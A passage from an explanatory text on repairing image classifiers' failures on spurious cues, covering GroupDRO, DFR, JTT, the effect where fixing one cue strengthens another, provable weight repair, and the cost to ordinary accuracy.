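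People see all the ring attacks as one weakness and can counter each of them equally easily. The repaired networks evidently learned to handle certain rings without learning the general rule. Failures that fit one human description can therefore have different causes inside a network. An engineer who repairs a classifier's failures on "frogs on a pale background" could have the same problem, so it is essential to test the repair on new failures of the same kind.

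Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so training on enough different attacks might eventually work. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as repairing the program.

### Reweighting and retraining the last layer

Once slice discovery has identified a group on which a classifier often fails, an engineer can make that group count more in training. For the X-ray classifier that relied on chest drains, the groups could be patients with and without a collapsed lung, each divided into those with and without a drain. A common method, GroupDRO, works as follows:

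1. Give each group a weight q.
2. Calculate the average loss in each group.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to lower the weighted loss, then return to step 2.

A group gains weight when its loss is high. For example, with η = 0.1 and losses of 2 and 0.5, the first group's weight grows by about 16% relative to the second's at each step.

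Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs less computation. It retrains only the last layer, using data in which all groups are equally common. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, gives more weight to the images it got wrong, and trains again. JTT needs group labels only for validation images.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared these methods by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

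| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, hardest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 34.1% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 26.6% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 40.2% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 44.1% |

Repairs can therefore help a great deal when the engineer knows the groups, though none of these methods did well on Spawrious.

Retraining only the last layer works if the earlier layers already compute what the classifier needs. Alavi trained a network from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs in images with four misleading cues, such as a coloured border. Retraining the whole network on images with altered cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, because the earlier layers had never learned to represent the animals well.

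Zhang and colleagues tested whether the slices found by GH-ESD lead to useful repairs. They had used GH-ESD to confirm that object detectors perform poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person. They then used it to mark likely cases among 3,252 training photographs and retrained a detector with a version of GroupDRO. The detector's score for bicycles, which is higher when it finds more of them with fewer false alarms, rose from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100. Ordinary further training raised it only to 28.6.

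The slice may not explain the whole difference. The reweighted training also used a learning rate five times as high, so each step changed the network more. With η at 0.00001, about 2,000 steps would change a group's weight by only 2% if its loss were around 1. Starting every group at the same weight, however rare it was, may have mattered more. The scores also cover all bicycles, so they do not show how much the partly hidden ones improved.

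How well a classifier repair works can depend heavily on which slices the engineer uses. On CelebA, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% with slices from GH-ESD, 82.7% with slices from Domino and 60.0% with slices from another program, FACTS. On Waterbirds, the three results were within two percentage points of each other.

### Repairing one cue can strengthen another

UrbanCars consists of composite images that show a car, a background and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier has to decide whether the car is a city type or a country type. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, so the classifier can rely on either. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, repaired such classifiers using labels for one cue or both. The last three columns show how many points accuracy drops when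 a cue does not match the car:

| Repair | Labels used | Ordinary accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
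| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When GroupDRO used only the background labels, it reduced the classifier's dependence on the background but more than doubled the accuracy drop caused by a misleading object. With only the object labels, the reverse happened. An engineer who tested only the cue used in training would have seen only the improvement.

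DFR's results depend heavily on the setup. With labels for both cues, its accuracy in these experiments was about 44.5% on inputs where both cues were misleading, compared with 86.9% on the worst group in Alavi's experiments.

In 2026, Alavi explained the effect with a simple model. Each cue adds to the score when it fits the correct class and subtracts when it misleads, and the classifier is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car itself contributes 2, the background 1.5 and the object 2.5. The repair removes the background's influence completely.

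| Images | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues fit | 2 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 6 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 2 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 3 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Only the object misleads | 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both mislead | 2 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

Before the repair, a helpful background outweighed a misleading object, and the repair removed that help. The lowest score rose from −2 to −0.5, and Alavi proved that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as a repair covers more cues. But the overall failure rate can still rise. It would go from 0.25% to 5% with the group sizes in UrbanCars, where only the object misleads in 4.75% of training images and both the object and the background mislead in 0.25%.

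In this model, an incomplete repair is enough when the car's own contribution exceeds the combined contribution of all remaining cues. Removing the object's influence would be enough here, because the car contributes 2 and the remaining cues contribute a total of 1.5.

Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Removing the influence of the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both influences raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

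Another of Alavi's experiments tested whether a repair carries over to cues it does not cover. It added eight misleading cues to the images of cats and dogs and repaired the network against only four of them. On images where only the unrepaired cues were misleading, accuracy fell by 42.4 points. Artificial cues that are stronger than the animal itself are an extreme case, but the repair did not teach the network to ignore misleading cues in general.

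These repairs used images edited to change the background or watermark, so how well they worked depended on the editing. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy after the background repair fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Engineers may also be unaware of a cue. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They proposed training a separate last layer for each type of cue and combining the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, this kept all three drops below 6 points, but the method requires knowing the cues in advance.

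### Provable repair

Further training does not guarantee that a network will get even the known failures right. Provable repair does, by treating the change in the weights as an optimisation problem. The network whose failing set was two triangles can serve as an example. Its score is

s = a·ReLU(x₁ − 0.25) + b·ReLU(x₂ − 0.25) + c,

with a = b = 1 and c = −0.5, and it answers 1 when s is positive. At (0.9, 0.05), the score is 0.15, but the correct class is 0. To repair this point by changing only the last layer, the engineer needs

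0.65a + c ≤ 0.

A linear program can find the smallest total change to a, b and c that achieves this, which is to lower c from −0.5 to −0.65. The repaired network is right at (0.9, 0.05), but even this smallest change raises the share of the square on which it fails from 6.25% to 11.9%. For example, it outputs 0 at (0.55, 0.55), where the correct class is 1.

The engineer can add constraints that protect inputs the network already gets right. But no change to the last layer can remove every failure, because the second unit gives 0 whenever x₂ is at most 0.25. The last layer therefore gives the same output for (0.9, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.2), which belong to different classes. The cause is in the first layer, and changing both thresholds there from 0.25 to 0 and c to −1 makes the network right everywhere.

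Changing an earlier layer is harder, because it can also change which units are on. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. One copy stays unchanged and determines which units are on. The other computes the output, and only its weights change. For any given input, the output then depends linearly on the changes within one layer, so a linear program can find the smallest repair.

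Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. They describe a digit classifier with 96.5% accuracy on clear images and 20% on foggy ones. A line of images with different amounts of fog connects each clear image to its foggy version. The method divides this line into segments on which the classifier is linear and requires the right answer at both ends of each segment, which guarantees the right answer everywhere in between. They report that their repairs carried over to similar failures without much damage elsewhere. But this division is practical only in one or two dimensions, and the ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

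More recent methods extend repair to other kinds of networks and requirements. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) looks for the smallest change to the last layer that meets a fairness requirement for whole sets of similar inputs. *WARP* (2026) repairs inner layers of text transformers, where earlier provable methods had changed only the last layer. It guarantees the right answer on every example used in the repair and adds constraints to protect previously correct inputs. Repairs that used more examples generalized better to unseen adversarial inputs, but the guarantee does not cover those inputs.

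Repairing every input in a region may be even harder than verifying it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether changing at most k weights can make a network meet a specification throughout a region. Checking a proposed repair requires proving that no failing input remains. If the new weights come from a finite list, the problem belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains all of NP and is probably larger. The paper conjectures that the problem is among the hardest in that class.

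### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Repairs can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network makes several times as many errors on unaltered test images as the best ordinary classifiers. On UrbanCars, repairing both cues with GroupDRO lowered ordinary accuracy from 97.6% to 91.6%.

Repair does not always cause the loss. The classifier from Ziegler's team wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences with or without adversarial training. The team had set a very strict threshold for all versions, and found that this hardly affected the quality of the finished stories because the generator could try another sentence.

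Removing a misleading cue can lower accuracy, because the cue usually helps. In Alavi's images of cats and dogs with four cues, the unrepaired network was right 99.2% of the time when the cues were as reliable as in training, while a network that used only the animal could reach about 73%. But the unrepaired network's accuracy can fall to zero if the cues stop matching the animal.
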